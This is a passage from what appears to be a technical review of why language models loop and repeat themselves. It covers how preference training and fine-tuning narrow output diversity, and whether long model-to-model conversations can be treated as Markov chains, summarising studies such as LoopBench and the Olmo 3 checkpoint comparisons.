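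The order reversed within a single list, where a model usually began with correct items, then invented some, and finally repeated itself. So even a model that rarely repeats itself in a short answer may do so in a long one. A conversation could also become repetitive once its subject is exhausted, though listing facts is a much narrower task. Raising the temperature reduced repetition but led to more invented items, which are harder for readers to notice.

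In this study's task, the finished instruction-tuned models of 2024 were less repetitive than the base models. This is evidence against the idea that post-training as a whole makes models more repetitive. The study did not isolate preference training, so it cannot show what that stage does.

### Looping returns in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do not follow this ordering. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model attempted each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times.

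This criterion is strict to avoid counting harmless repetition. Under a looser one, 10 tokens appearing 10 times, the looping rate of one small model rose from 30% to 84%, but on inspection nearly all the extra cases were harmless, such as a formula that the model had to use several times.

That small model was OpenThinker3-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter "student" trained by distillation, which means it learned to imitate text written by a larger "teacher", QwQ-32B. At temperature 0, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop about as often, so the difference must come from something the student failed to learn. In line with this, a 7-billion-parameter student of the same teacher looped in 10% of its responses. The smaller student also looped more on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%).

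The effect of difficulty fits the earlier finding that models repeat themselves when they are uncertain. But the reasoning versions of Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 looped heavily, while some of their instruction-tuned counterparts barely looped, so more advanced training no longer means less repetition. Pipis and colleagues think this is probably because reasoning data contains a lot of restating and backtracking, which gives a model more ways to loop.

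Phi-4's reasoning versions were also the only ones to loop more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they reached the token limit. Uncertainty about the mathematics can't explain this, because the models had already solved the problem. It looks more like the repeated goodbyes between two copies of a model, which also have to keep generating text after the task is over.

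### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that errors in learning can produce loops. The first, which they call risk aversion, can occur when the right next step in a solution is hard to identify but an easy step, such as restating the problem, is always available. A student that cannot distinguish the right step from other hard candidates spreads its probability over all of them, so the easy step can become the most likely.

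Their Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. Suppose there are *n* equally common situations, each with its own correct action. In the training data, the correct action follows with probability 1 − *p*, and the same easy action follows with probability *p* in every situation. A learner that cannot distinguish the situations must use one set of probabilities for all of them: *q*₀ for the easy action and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ for the hard ones. Standard training minimises the average loss

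−*p* log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*) × (log *q*₁ + … + log *q*ₙ),

where the probabilities must add up to 1. The minimum is where each probability equals the overall frequency of its action. The easy action therefore gets *p*, and each hard action gets (1 − *p*)/*n*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the easy action has a probability of 0.30 and each hard action has 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the easy action every time, even though the correct hard action appears in 70% of training cases. If the easy action leads back to the same situation, the model loops endlessly. With only two hard actions, each would have a probability of 0.35 and greedy decoding would at least move forward, but with three or more it picks the easy action.

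The proposition assumes a learner that ignores the context, whereas a real language model can use its context to track how often it has gone back. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch to find paths through a network with a start point, a hub and five branches, one of which led to the goal. The training paths moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise returned to the start. When the branches were long, the models could not learn which one was right. Under greedy decoding, they often went back and forth between the start and the hub, and they reached the goal in 5% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the models could learn the right one, and the loops almost disappeared.

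The larger models also give some support to the risk-aversion explanation. On one AIME problem about pairing letters into two-letter words, the student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, ended up repeating that each word is its two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's and 1 of the student's. Risk aversion predicts this difference, but the evidence comes from a single problem.

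### Small errors that persist

The second mechanism doesn't require a hard step. In another version of the network task, the training paths chose among the five branches at random and returned to the start after a wrong choice. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the errors tended to persist. The same branch ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the start. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. The model took its most-visited branch about 12 times per path on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

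The bias was at least partly in what the model had learned, and not just a result of copying its own earlier choice. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes that branch. Training the model on paths that slightly avoided branches already tried eliminated the greedy loops.

Raising the temperature works much better against persistent small errors than against a hard step. With persistent small errors, the model succeeded about 99% of the time at every temperature tested above 0. With a hard step, a model trained on paths that sometimes explored wrong branches still took an average of 67 steps at temperature 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. For this reason, Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. OpenThinker3 also stopped looping at high temperatures but still wrote longer solutions than its teacher.

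The network task also suggests how self-reinforcement can arise from very few examples. When one training path in a thousand only went back and forth between the start and the hub, the model's probability of going back rose toward 1 as a loop continued. An ideal predictor would behave the same way. A trip to the hub and straight back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary path but is certain in a looping path, so each trip multiplies the odds that the path is a looping one by almost five. After six trips, odds of 1 to 999 have become about 12 to 1 in favour. Repeated sentences make up only 0.02% of Wikipedia text, but that may be enough to produce self-reinforcement for the same reason.

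These small models had no preference training and no exposure to human language. They show that imperfect learning is enough to produce loops, but they don't show how much of the looping in a released model it accounts for.

### Number loops and statement loops

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test designed to provoke loops. It has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are long calculations, such as square roots, and four are puzzles that require tracking many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Some divisions correctly give a recurring decimal, so the problems ask for at most 500 digits to distinguish a runaway loop from a long answer.

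The researchers distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. The table shows how often each type occurred in five of the models they tested.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | base | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | instruction-tuned | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
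| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |

Numerical loops appear in every type of model, including base models. Statement loops, which are closer to what happens in conversations, occur mostly in reasoning models. The LoopBench rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because the benchmark's instructions require models to write out every intermediate step, and the same models looped in at most 10% of AIME problems.

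Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan's data, the total looping rate among the DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, while the Qwen3 reasoning models stayed near 30% at every size. Larger size probably reduces looping within some model families, but matters less than how a model was trained.

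They also examined attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. In their main example, most of the attention went to the very beginning of the text and to the latest 128 tokens, a pattern they describe as V-shaped. Once a loop fills those latest tokens, the model draws mostly on copies of the same passage, which makes another copy more likely. This would explain self-reinforcement in a long text. However, the evidence is a correlation. Attention to the repeated tokens rises as the loop continues, but that doesn't prove that this attention keeps the loop going.

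In statement loops, the ideas began repeating before the wording did. The researchers sorted sentences into 200 groups according to the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Shortly before a verbatim loop, the text was already cycling through the same few groups in different words. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became unusually frequent, as the model kept restarting an argument without making progress. A researcher who looks only for repeated strings would therefore date the start of a loop too late.

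This early phase makes it possible to predict loops. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to score each sentence by how loop-like its hidden states were. They kept a running total of how far the scores exceeded their normal level, and raised an alarm when the total stayed high for several sentences. Across eight models, this caught 64–76% of statement loops, on average about 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal responses. About half of the test cases were loops. If only 5% of responses looped, even the detector with the fewest false alarms would raise about six false alarms for every loop it caught.

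### Models fed their own output

All the loops described so far occurred in a single growing text, where the model could copy what it had already written. In two other experiments, the model saw only its latest output, and cycles still appeared.

In the paraphrasing study by Wang and colleagues, repeatedly paraphrased texts came to alternate between two versions. The main test used 1,000 English sentences and eight models. The average similarity between versions two rounds apart ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The texts still alternated under random switching between four prompts, and even between four different models. Each source text leads to its own pair of versions because a paraphrase has to keep the meaning. This creates a very large number of small basins of attraction, unlike the bliss state, which conversations on many subjects can reach.

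The length of the cycle seems to follow from the task. A paraphrase must differ from its input, and the version before the input is a likely output that meets this requirement. When the researchers also showed the model that earlier version and required the new paraphrase to differ from both, the cycle grew to three steps. The instruction therefore explains why the texts alternate, but not why the model produces so few different versions.

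That narrowness came partly from the procedure, in which the program generated ten candidates each round and kept the most probable one, which favours convergence. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the cycle. Other tasks that a model can easily reverse showed similar cycles, with scores of 0.86 for polishing a text and 0.65 for making it more formal.

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) repeated the exercise with computer programs. Some systems search for better programs by having a language model modify existing ones and keeping the best. The study removed the selection step and accepted every valid change, so that only the model's own tendencies could determine how the programs changed. In each of 150 chains (50 prompt wordings for each of three starting programs), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite modified a small program for steering an agent around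 a grid 300 times in a row at temperature 1.

In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures in 300 steps. Programs that differed only in details such as left or right counted as the same structure. A conventional method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143 structures from the same starting points, so much more variety was possible. Many chains ended in short cycles, and in one example two programs alternated for most of the run.

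The wording of the prompt greatly affected how many structures appeared. Asking for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures over 30 runs, while asking for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. Small changes tend to preserve a program's structure, so some of this convergence follows from the instruction. But other prompts with seemingly similar meanings also gave very different results, which is harder to explain that way.

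Models differed just as much. With the same four prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure and six programs, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 225 structures. Each model had only one run per prompt, but the ranking was largely the same across prompts. Reasoning was associated with more variety here, although it was associated with loops in mathematics. The difference may be because each modification started from a fresh context, so repetitive reasoning could not accumulate from one step to the next.

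These counts show that individual chains become narrow and keep returning to the same few programs, but not that chains with different starting programs end in the same place, which the test of convergence requires. Neither experiment can separate the effects of training, because Gurkan and colleagues used released assistants throughout and the open models in the paraphrasing study were all instruction-tuned. Running the same chains with a base model, given a few examples of the task instead of an instruction, would take little compute and would test whether the cycles were there before post-training.

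## How does preference training narrow what a model says?

Base models also loop, so preference training cannot be the only source of repetition. The mathematics of its objective explains why preference training can reduce the range of answers a model gives to a single prompt, but the measurements are less clear-cut. In the model family with the most detailed published record, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than preference training did.

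### The objective behind RLHF

RLHF starts from a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint, and trains a copy of it to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original. For a given prompt, the training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the copy's distribution over responses and π_ref is the reference model's. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, take each response the copy might write, find the logarithm of how many times likelier the copy makes it than the reference does, and average over the copy's responses. The result is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the price of disagreement.

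The distribution that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see where the exponential comes from, imagine moving a little probability from answer B to answer A. The average reward changes in proportion to r(A) − r(B), and the penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) and log(π(B)/π_ref(B)). At the best point the two changes cancel, which gives

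log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

So for a given β, a fixed difference in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by a fixed factor, which grows very quickly as β shrinks. DPO has the same optimum.

### From a 60% majority to 98% of answers

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between A and B equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. Here the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the difference is log 1.5, about 0.405. With β = 0.1, the formula divides this difference by 0.1, which raises the odds to the tenth power, about 58. The trained model therefore gives answer A about 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would give A 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it.

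The table shows how often the optimal model gives answer A for majorities of different sizes.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved the general version of this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and gave 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. The reward model in the example matches the split among raters exactly. The exaggeration comes from dividing by a small β, so collecting more ratings would not remove it.

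The reference model still has some influence. If it had produced B nine times as often as A, then with the same raters and β = 0.1, the trained model would produce A about 87% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which uses one coefficient, β, for two effects. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and it holds the model close to the reference model. A stronger penalty would have kept the answers at 60–40, but raising β also limits how much the model can learn from its raters. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives each effect its own coefficient. With the coefficient for variety set to 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, adjusted for what the reference model already favoured.

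In the experiments with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an intermediate setting worked best because quality fell as variety approached the proportional level. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the ordinary DPO model kept writing about a "Dr. Amelia". Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 produced more names but also many non-words. The new method produced varied stories with much less garbled text.

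Sharpening a model's answers toward the majority preference is sometimes useful. In one preference dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. Amplifying the majority's choice filters out this error, much as a vote does. But when raters disagree because their tastes or opinions differ, it removes the minority's answer.

### When several answers are equally good

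Many prompts have several good answers that raters like equally. In RLVR, correct answers tie exactly because they all earn the same reward. When answers tie, the formula keeps the odds between them the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that such training never makes a rare correct answer as likely as a common one. But if the rewards differ by only 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer are multiplied by more than 10⁴³.

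Researchers tested the case of a tie by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either "1" or "2", with full reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the original model had already favoured. Under the formula, a tie should preserve the original model's odds of giving each answer. Unless that model hardly ever wrote "2", something in the training process must have narrowed the answers more than the formula requires.

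*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers a likely explanation. It considers a model that chooses among a few outcomes and is trained in small steps to increase its average reward. At each step, an outcome receives a push equal to its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.5. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average is 0.5, and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. But the first receives a push of 0.15 and the second only 0.10, so the more common answer's lead grows although it is no better. The push weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches the reward for a correct answer.

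Sinha and colleagues' theorem describes only the reward term, so it doesn't support their claim that the resulting collapse is inevitable even with a KL penalty. They accept elsewhere that a well-tuned penalty can oppose the pressure towards collapse. Their account is compatible with the criticism by Slocum and colleagues, because the reward concentrates probability and a penalty with a small β only weakly counteracts this.

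*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way training can miss the ideal solution. When rewards are 0 or 1, that solution is the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out, which would keep all the variety among the correct ones. A real network may be unable to represent this distribution exactly. In that case, when β is small, correctness outweighs everything else, and a model that repeats one reliable answer scores better than one that gives many answers and is sometimes wrong.

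Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, and many of their runs then produced "1" and "2" about equally often. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the outcome occurs. In a grid world with several equally good destinations, a model trained the ordinary way went almost always to one of them, while a model trained with the divided rewards reached them all.

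### Raters prefer familiar text

Raters may also break ties in a consistent direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour typical text because familiar wording is easier to read and seems more trustworthy. They model the reward as the true usefulness of a response plus α times its log-probability under a base model. Putting this reward into the formula raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α equalled β, the exponent would be 2, and if the reference model produces one joke twice as often as another equally good one, the trained model would produce it four times as often.

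To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model that supplied the probabilities. Both values are well above the usual β, but dividing α by β would be misleading because the estimate used the average log-probability per token. More probable text may also be clearer, so raters may be rewarding good writing as well as familiarity.

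If the effect is real, preference training would narrow a model's output towards whatever was already most typical of its base model. An attractor could then originate in the base model and become dominant through preference training.

### How much variety does training remove in practice?

The formula describes training that has reached its optimum, and real training usually stops earlier. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary chat prompts. Two standard algorithms hardly changed the average number of distinct kinds of answer (4.01 before, 3.96 and 3.88 after), but the spread of meanings fell by about an eighth.

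Early measurements were mixed too. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both for the same article and across different articles. They saw no meaningful difference in variety on instruction-following tasks, according to the review of earlier work in Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

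The most detailed comparison is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks covering summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested values. Each checkpoint wrote 16 responses to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They measured diversity mainly by the average distance in meaning between pairs of responses.

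The checkpoints come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. Think models are reasoning models, and their SFT data came from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT continued from the Think SFT checkpoint, with examples from a broader set of sources. For the six RL-Zero models, reinforcement learning started directly from the base model.

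The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both of the full lines, the largest loss of diversity came at SFT, before any preference training. DPO had less diversity left to remove in the Think line, and it also removed a smaller share of what remained, about 11% compared with 37% in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's responses are nearly alike, the model also distinguishes less between the preferred and rejected examples, so DPO changes little. The two lines used partly different preference pairs, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test this explanation.

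The loss of diversity seems to depend heavily on the composition of the SFT data. Two related teachers supplied all of the Think examples, and a model that imitates them learns their narrow range. Training the same checkpoint on the broader Instruct data then restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Some of the loss at SFT may come from the teachers' own post-training, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of imitation.

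The RL-Zero result is evidence against the idea that collapse is inevitable. These models were trained with no KL penalty (β = 0), where the formula puts all the probability on the highest-reward answers, yet they kept 93% of the base model's diversity. The kind of reward made some difference, since models that learned to follow instructions kept 99% and models that learned to write code that passes tests kept 88%. But RL-Zero models also improved much less, so they may have kept their diversity partly because training changed them less. They solved 50–61% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for Instruct, and a judge found their stories no better than the base model's.

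The comparison probably understates the losses. The base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1.0, and sampling it at 0.6 to match the other models would have made its responses less varied than usual.

### Fewer meanings in more varied words

Post-training made Olmo 3's stories more alike in meaning but not in wording. On a set of story prompts, the base model's 16 responses amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, counting near-duplicates as one, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Over the same stages, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of distinct word sequences. The set of stories became more uniform, but individual stories improved, with a judge preferring the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

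Counting repeated phrases would miss this kind of narrowing, just as it misses the start of a statement loop.

A fall in variety can also be an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct responses, on six tasks with checkable answers. If the fall persisted among correct responses, the model had lost good alternatives as well as errors. The share of the fall that persisted was

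- 83% for instructions with checkable requirements,
- 57–64% for mathematics,
- 38% for one set of programming problems (MBPP), and
- less than 10% for another (HumanEval).

When a model loses good alternatives, sampling several answers and taking the most common one helps less. On the grade-school problems, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4. On questions that test popular misconceptions, the majority answer was less accurate than a single attempt, because the models' answers tended to converge on the misconception.

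Responses to contested questions can't be filtered for correctness, because these questions have no correct answers. On one set of prompts about values, the Think model's responses were 78% less diverse than the base model's, but they still sometimes contradicted each other. The Instruct model's responses became more uniform in both position and wording.

### Verifiable rewards can narrow a model too

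Training without preference data can also narrow what a model says. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data and tested it on two harder benchmarks. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

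The researchers attribute this to overtraining. During training, the model attempted each problem eight times. If it solves a problem on one attempt in eight, the chance that it fails all of 256 attempts is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 10¹⁵. Further training on that problem can hardly improve its chance of success within 256 attempts, but still shifts probability toward the solutions it already samples most. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed all eight times, its success rate within 256 attempts on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

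This narrowing also spreads to other prompts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models gave fewer different answers even to questions they had never solved, where there was no successful answer to reinforce. This matters for self-play because long conversations between two copies of a model are probably rare in training data, so any effect of preference training or RLVR on them would have to carry over from other prompts.

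### Fine-tuning can also restore variety

Models can be too varied as well as too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with people by measuring how often two independent answers to the same question agree. If people split 60–40 between two answers, two of them agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model gives the majority answer 98% of the time, two of its answers agree about 96% of the time, so the ratio of the model's agreement rate to people's is about 1.85. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied.

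Four small instruction-tuned models were tested on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. After supervised fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the fourth model's ratio rose to 2.2 before coming back down.

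On programming problems, two of the models initially wrote more varied solutions than human programmers, and two wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions brought all four closer to the human level of variety.

Together with the Olmo results, this suggests that SFT teaches a model roughly the variety of its examples, given enough of them. A model trained on examples from two teacher models therefore produces a narrower range of answers than one trained on examples from a large sample of people. The optimum of preference training, by contrast, exaggerates a majority preference however much data there is. But Skobelev and colleagues trained each model for one kind of task with many human answers available, and it is unclear whether the method would work for a general assistant.

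### Is the variety lost or only hidden?

A model that gives one answer by default may still be able to give others. Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee and got the same pun about being mugged each time. When they asked for five jokes and the probability of each, it gave five different jokes. In creative writing, this kind of request made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

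Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the problem alone. They tried blanking out the Think models' reasoning, which reduced accuracy on hard problems and left the variety of final answers almost unchanged. This shows that the reasoning format is not the cause, but it provides little evidence about the effect of other prompts.

A similar dispute surrounds *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues reported that models from many families give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In their main example, requests for a metaphor about time produced two clusters of responses. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined that example with several methods and did not find the two clusters. They also object that the original paper used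 responses to unrelated prompts as its comparison, which makes any two answers to the same question look alike. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that prompting reliably increases variety. Convergence between companies' models might help explain why several of them reach the bliss state, but the evidence is too unsettled to support this explanation strongly.

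Stronger training can make it harder to get other answers from a model, even by asking for them. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to take one side in everyday decisions that involve cultural values, such as individual choice against the wishes of the group. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, which the researchers call default collapse. With more training, the models also stopped following prompts that explicitly told them to take the other side. Both effects appeared with SFT, RLHF and DPO, and the models became harder to steer with prompts as the penalty for departing from the original model weakened.

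In most of these failures, the model also could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the requested view. Further training that only taught Llama 3.1 to match answers to views raised its ability to follow the instructions from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while its default stayed largely the same. Part of this recovery may be due to the matching prompts being worded like the instructions. The original training was also extreme, since every example favoured one side, whereas a commercial model is trained for many goals at once.

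### From one reply to a hundred turns

A model that is narrow by default and hard to steer seems like a good candidate for settling into an attractor state. GPT-5.2 returned to checklists after a prompt had forbidden frameworks, which looks a little like lost steerability. But Dierking and colleagues tested only single answers and leave conversations to future work, and the other diversity measurements in this section are also of separate replies to a prompt.

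The variety of those replies does not determine where a conversation goes. If a model faced the same choice at each of 100 turns and took the common option 98.3% of the time, as in the example with β = 0.1, it would still take the rarer option at least once in about 82% of conversations. That rarer remark could move the conversation to a subject that no sample of first replies had suggested, but only if the other copy took it up. Conversely, a model with a 60–40 split at every turn could reach the same ending every time if both options led there.

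The RLHF objective is also not enough to determine whether a model will settle into an attractor state in a long conversation. It rewards a single response in a given context and does not account for how that response shapes the context of later turns.

If the narrowing of single replies determines where long conversations settle, conversations between Olmo 3 Think models should change most at SFT and hardly at all at DPO. Those between Instruct models should change at both stages, and those between RL-Zero models should look much like the base model's. Testing these predictions requires running whole conversations at each successive checkpoint.

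## Can a long conversation be described as a Markov chain?

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A chain can show how soon conversations reach an ending, how long they stay there, and what share of their turns they spend there. A conversation between language models is a Markov chain if each state is the whole transcript, but that chain is too large to be of much use. A chain with a few broad states, such as "working" and "farewell", is more informative, but it is an approximation that has to be tested.

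A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities for the states that stays the same when the chain takes another step. If a chain has only one, it gives the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state. The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs to get close to this distribution from any starting state. In a slowly mixing chain, the starting state still matters after many steps.

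### Treating every context as a state

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens exactly as a Markov chain. The state is the current context. Each step adds a token and, once the context is full, drops the oldest one. The next state depends only on the current one because the model has no other input. There are T + T² + … + Tᴷ possible states, which is roughly Tᴷ.

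The context grows until it is full, and from then on the chain moves only among the Tᴷ full contexts. Ordinary sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can get from any full context to any other in K steps by generating the new context's tokens in order. Zekri and colleagues prove that such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

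They also built a tiny example with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context of three tokens, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They trained a small GPT-like model on a sequence of 40 digits and calculated how quickly its chain converged to the stationary distribution. The chain took about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps.

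If the theorem applied directly to conversations, no ending would be permanent. Two copies of a model saying goodbye to each other would eventually write about something else, because every text has a nonzero probability. Every attractor would be metastable, and the practical question would be how long a conversation stays in it.

### Why the theorem says little about real chats

Zekri and colleagues also give a limit on how slowly the chain can converge. After the model has written enough tokens to fill its context *m* times, the probability of any state differs from its stationary value by at most

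(1 − 2ε)^(*m* − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. From any full context, K steps can lead to Tᴷ different contexts. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/Tᴷ.

For GPT-3, 1/Tᴷ is about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸. The model would have to write more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ tokens before the limit fell to one half. The paper's convergence curves for real language models use ε = 10⁻⁶, which is impossible with vocabularies and contexts of that size. Real models may converge much faster than the limit requires, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to do so within a conversation.

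A thirty-turn chat also usually fits within the model's context window. It then passes only through contexts shorter than the window, which have zero probability under the stationary distribution. If a chat outgrows the window, the software may summarise the older messages instead of dropping the oldest token, which makes it a different chain.

How the software picks tokens can also break the theorem's assumptions. Greedy decoding gives every token but one a probability of zero, and many sampling methods exclude unlikely tokens. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the standard condition for a chain to settle into a single distribution: it must be able to reach every context from every other, and it must not cycle with a fixed period. When some tokens have zero probability, the contexts may include several loops that the chain can enter but not leave. Each loop is a permanent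 attractor, and the opening can determine which one the conversation ends in.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves that a model with a limited context has at least one stationary distribution, and that greedy decoding always ends in a repeating cycle if it runs for long enough. Because the number of possible contexts is finite, one must eventually recur, and the model then repeats the same continuation. But the proof allows a cycle as long as the number of possible contexts, so it doesn't explain why the loops that people observe are so short.

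### Slow settling and long traps

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase single sentences, so the latest sentence was the state of the chain. Greedy decoding soon led to a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

With sampling, the chains took much longer to settle, and 500 steps were not enough even with single sentences as states. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each of 450 sentences 500 times in a row at temperature 0.7. In the last 50 steps, between 66% and 76% of the chains, depending on the source of the sentences, still produced at least one new sentence. The researchers also estimated transition probabilities from the first half of each chain and used the resulting stationary distribution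 to predict how often each sentence would appear in the second half. The sentence frequencies from the first half were a better predictor.

A chain can have a single stationary distribution and still stay in one region for a very long time. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studies BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words. The procedure repeatedly hides one random word of a text and has the model choose a replacement. The text can get stuck in one region of meaning for hundreds or thousands of steps before it moves on.

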